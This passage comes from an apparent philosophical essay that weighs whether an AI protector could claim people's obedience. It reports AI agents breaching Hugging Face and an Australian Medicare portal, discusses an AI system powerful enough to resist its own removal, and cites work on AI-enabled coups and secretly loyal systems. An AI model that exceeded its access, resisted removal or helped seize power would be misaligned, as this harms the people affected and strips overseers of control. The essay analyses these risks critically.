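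People would need other evidence, such as tests and blocked attacks, and someone other than the protector would have to examine it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes an AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that appeared highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals could discover this because sepsis is common. If a catastrophe has never happened, people might get no clear sign that their protector is useless until it does.

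Outside checking is also hardest where secrecy is justified. In July 2026 Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, so specialists could examine the work. In December Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had found encryption flaws, but they named no algorithm and withheld their methods because publication could have helped attackers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's article *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

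Both statements could be true, since a flaw may matter greatly to intelligence agencies before it matters to shoppers. But ordinary people could not judge for themselves. After the US government briefed it, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record. A check by qualified outsiders is probably the best people can hope for when the details are dangerous. It may be enough to justify following advice to replace old encryption, but it is a weak basis for a general duty to obey, because a protector that controls the evidence of danger could claim that duty whenever it liked. Bernard Williams would not have counted people's gratitude in the protector's favour if the protector had also produced the beliefs behind that gratitude.

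### Threats that the protector helped to create

It is unclear whether AI companies are legitimate protectors or racketeers in Tilly's sense. In August 2026, they and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some signatories build the kind of model that makes such attacks cheaper.

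OpenAI's own systems had already done some damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. In June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age, the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September.

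The companies reply that somebody would find these dangers anyway. In their December statement they said that the weaknesses in the mathematics "have always existed", that finding them early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. This is a good reply about cryptography, because the companies discovered the weaknesses and did not create them. It doesn't excuse the break-ins, which OpenAI's own systems carried out. Nobody intended the break-ins, so they were not a protection racket, but a company cannot claim people's obedience for protecting them from its own accidents.

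How much a protector has done for people depends on what one compares it with. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build a powerful AI system that could also guard against other AI systems.

| What the firm does | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Never builds the system | 1% | 9.6% |
| Builds it but protects nobody | 2% | 18.3% |
| Builds it and protects people | 0.8% | 7.7% |

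The firm can say that its protection lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.8%, a benefit of 1.2 percentage points. A critic can answer that the risk would have been 1% if the firm had never built anything, so the firm has reduced it by only 0.2 points overall. Both figures are correct, but 1 point of the firm's 1.2 comes from undoing risk that the firm itself added.

The larger figure is the right one for deciding whether the firm, having built the system, may now stop protecting people. It plainly may not, since stopping would more than double the risk. But this shows how strong the firm's duty is, and nobody owes the firm anything for fulfilling it. A pedestrian does not have to obey a driver who brakes for him, even though her braking may save his life. If the protection worked less well and brought the risk down only to 1.2%, the firm could still claim an improvement of 0.8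 percentage points, although everybody would be worse off than if the firm had never existed.

The firm's strongest reply is that a rival would have built the system if it had not, so the risk would have been 2% anyway and the firm deserves credit for the full 1.2 points. This might be true, and it would matter a good deal to how we judge the firm. But every firm in a race has reason to believe the same thing, and if each builds because it expects the others to, each is part of the reason the others build. Herz described states arming against one another in the same way. Even if the firm deserves the credit, it would be for providing a benefit, and the claim that a benefit creates a duty to obey would still need a defence.

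### Commands that go beyond protection

Even a protector who asked only for what protection requires could ask a great deal when guarding against rare disasters. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world income. He also expects that, if terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

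Bostrom is describing what might work, and he warns that such surveillance could help despots and silence unpopular opinions. He says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but the cameras would record everything else too. So if protection required the Panopticon, a rule that the protector may command only what protection requires would not limit the protector much. People would also want a rule about means, like Buchanan's requirement that a government protect basic rights in ways that respect those rights.

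Limits that look firm at the start may also fail later. Rost describes three ways a capable AI system could outgrow its mandate. Legislatures might see how well it works and give it more tasks, each by a proper vote. In a crisis, it might act outside its powers, and people would approve afterwards because it had succeeded. The boundary of its field may also be unclear from the start. A system that guards against engineered diseases has to watch laboratories, which buy supplies by post and employ people who travel, so it could soon have reasons to watch the post and the airports.

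In November 2026 there was a public quarrel over whether people should willingly step aside in favour of AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Mills, some people at Anthropic thought that sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

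Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. Mills, in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

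All three men run competing businesses, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do with a monopoly on protection. Amodei's sentence is still the clearest statement of the point at issue, because in it he denies that providing security gives people a right to rule. If he means it, he rejects the fourth step of the argument even for a company like his own.

### Removing a protector that fails

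Hobbes held that subjects' duty to obey ended once the sovereign could no longer protect them. In his time, a king who lost a war usually also lost the power to punish deserters, because he relied on the same army for defense and enforcement. A modern protector could fail to protect people and still be able to punish them. A system that missed a dangerous virus might still control the cameras and police drones, so people would have to keep obeying it even though they no longer had a duty to. A complete failure might leave no survivors to be released from that duty.

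People therefore need to be able to remove a protector when there is evidence that it is about to fail, before it does. Rost draws a comparison with the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. None of these conditions would hold for an AI system far more powerful than its overseers.

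Rost argues that people could remove such a system only if it was willing to be removed, if its design made resistance impossible, or if it was not clever enough to resist. The first possibility assumes that somebody has already given it the right aims. Nobody has shown how to achieve the second at that level of ability, and the third contradicts the assumption that the system is so capable. Rost allows a fourth possibility, that the system might decide it governs better when people trust it and can correct it. That would be welcome, but people would be relying on the system's own judgment.

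Human protectors could become just as hard to remove. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help, but AI systems could do much of their work. The paper's main concerns are systems that are loyal to a few leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who alone have access to the most powerful models. The argument for obedience starts from this last situation, in which the protector has exclusive control. On Tilly's account, Europeans got their rulers to provide real protection because the rulers needed their cooperation, and exclusive control of AI would take away that leverage.

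Making every protector easy to remove carries a serious risk. If the public can reach an off switch, an attacker may reach it too, and a protector that stops working whenever people are angry with it may stop when it is most needed. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can switch it off would reduce this danger, as would a fixed term after which its powers lapse unless a legislature renews them. These arrangements would probably make the protection a little less reliable, but people might reasonably accept that because a protector they cannot remove is also dangerous.

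### States that still protect people

Even a protector that guarded perfectly against an AI catastrophe would leave most of the work of government to others, such as settling disputes over wills and catching bicycle thieves. Herz's argument about nuclear weapons also left out this ordinary work.

A company that guarded the world would itself need police to keep intruders out of its data centres, courts to enforce its contracts, and a power grid. If living by somebody's protection creates a duty to obey, the company already owes obedience to the state that protects it. The principle also leads to trouble more generally, because modern life has many indispensable protectors. People in a valley may depend entirely on the engineers who look after the dam and on the only laboratory that makes a certain vaccine. They cannot owe general obedience to both, if only because the two might give contrary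 orders.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to guard against an AI catastrophe. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which says that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. Lawyers dispute how far that principle extends. But if the argument is right, a state that protects people from AI is giving them what it already owes them, and can hardly claim that this puts them under a new duty. The state would also have a reason to regulate any private protector.

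Some researchers doubt that safety has to come from one protector. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence, centred on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued that controlling who has advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, so society should also learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. To prepare for hackers, for example, hospitals can keep copies of their records offline and practise working without computers.

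If these defences work, the second step of the argument is false, because thousands of organisations are protecting people and none of them is indispensable. The change to new encryption standards is a good example. Bostrom's worst cases are different, because nobody recovers from a disaster that kills everyone, and a defence that works in most places is no use if a single failure can cause such a disaster. The main factual question in the dispute is whether AI will produce dangers of that kind, and nobody can yet answer it. The burden is on the would-be protector to show that it is irreplaceable, because it is asking for obedience, which ordinary defences do not require.

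### What three theories would require

Suppose a firm runs the only system able to detect AI-designed viruses before they spread, and independent inspectors have confirmed that it works. The elected government still governs the country justly, but it has no such system. The firm orders laboratories to stop certain experiments and a newspaper to stop criticising the firm.

Rous would tell people to obey the government, because the firm has not removed it from power. De facto theory helps the firm only if the firm takes over. Rous would then have people obey its lawful commands, and Hobbes would count everyone living openly under its rule as having agreed to it. That inference was doubtful even in Kent in 1649, when a man could at least try to leave for France. If the firm protected the whole world, people would have nowhere to go, whereas even Hume's man who was carried aboard a ship asleep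 could expect to get off at a port.

Klosko's theory of fairness gives a more plausible answer. Protection from an engineered plague is indispensable, so people must do their part if the burdens are reasonable and fairly shared. The laboratories should accept inspection, and taxpayers should help with the cost. They owe this to one another, not to the firm, which is at most the organiser. If the firm stopped its rivals' experiments while continuing the same work itself, the burdens would no longer be fair and the rivals would have good reason to object.

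The firm meets Waldron's condition of effectiveness, but the government is the just institution that people already recognise. The obvious course is for the legislature to bring the system under public law, with courts to hear complaints. People would then have a duty to comply with the system as part of their state.

His reasoning also applies beyond one country, because a virus that could start anywhere and kill everywhere would make everyone in the world neighbours who need common rules. So of the four protectors, his theory favours an alliance of states, provided that it is just and its members can enforce its rules.

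Buchanan would first ask whether the firm may use force. Where democratic institutions exist, the firm would need their authorisation, and it would have to respect the rights it claimed to protect. If it met these conditions, it might be allowed to close a laboratory whose owners had never agreed to its rules. It would still have no right to the owners' obedience, and it would not be allowed to silence the newspaper.

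The hardest case would be an emergency before any legislature had acted. If the system detected a virus leaking from a broken flask in a laboratory, and the firm told the technicians to seal the doors, they would have to do it at once, without waiting for a vote. But they would have the same duty if a cleaner had noticed the flask and raised the alarm, so the duty does not come from any authority the firm has.
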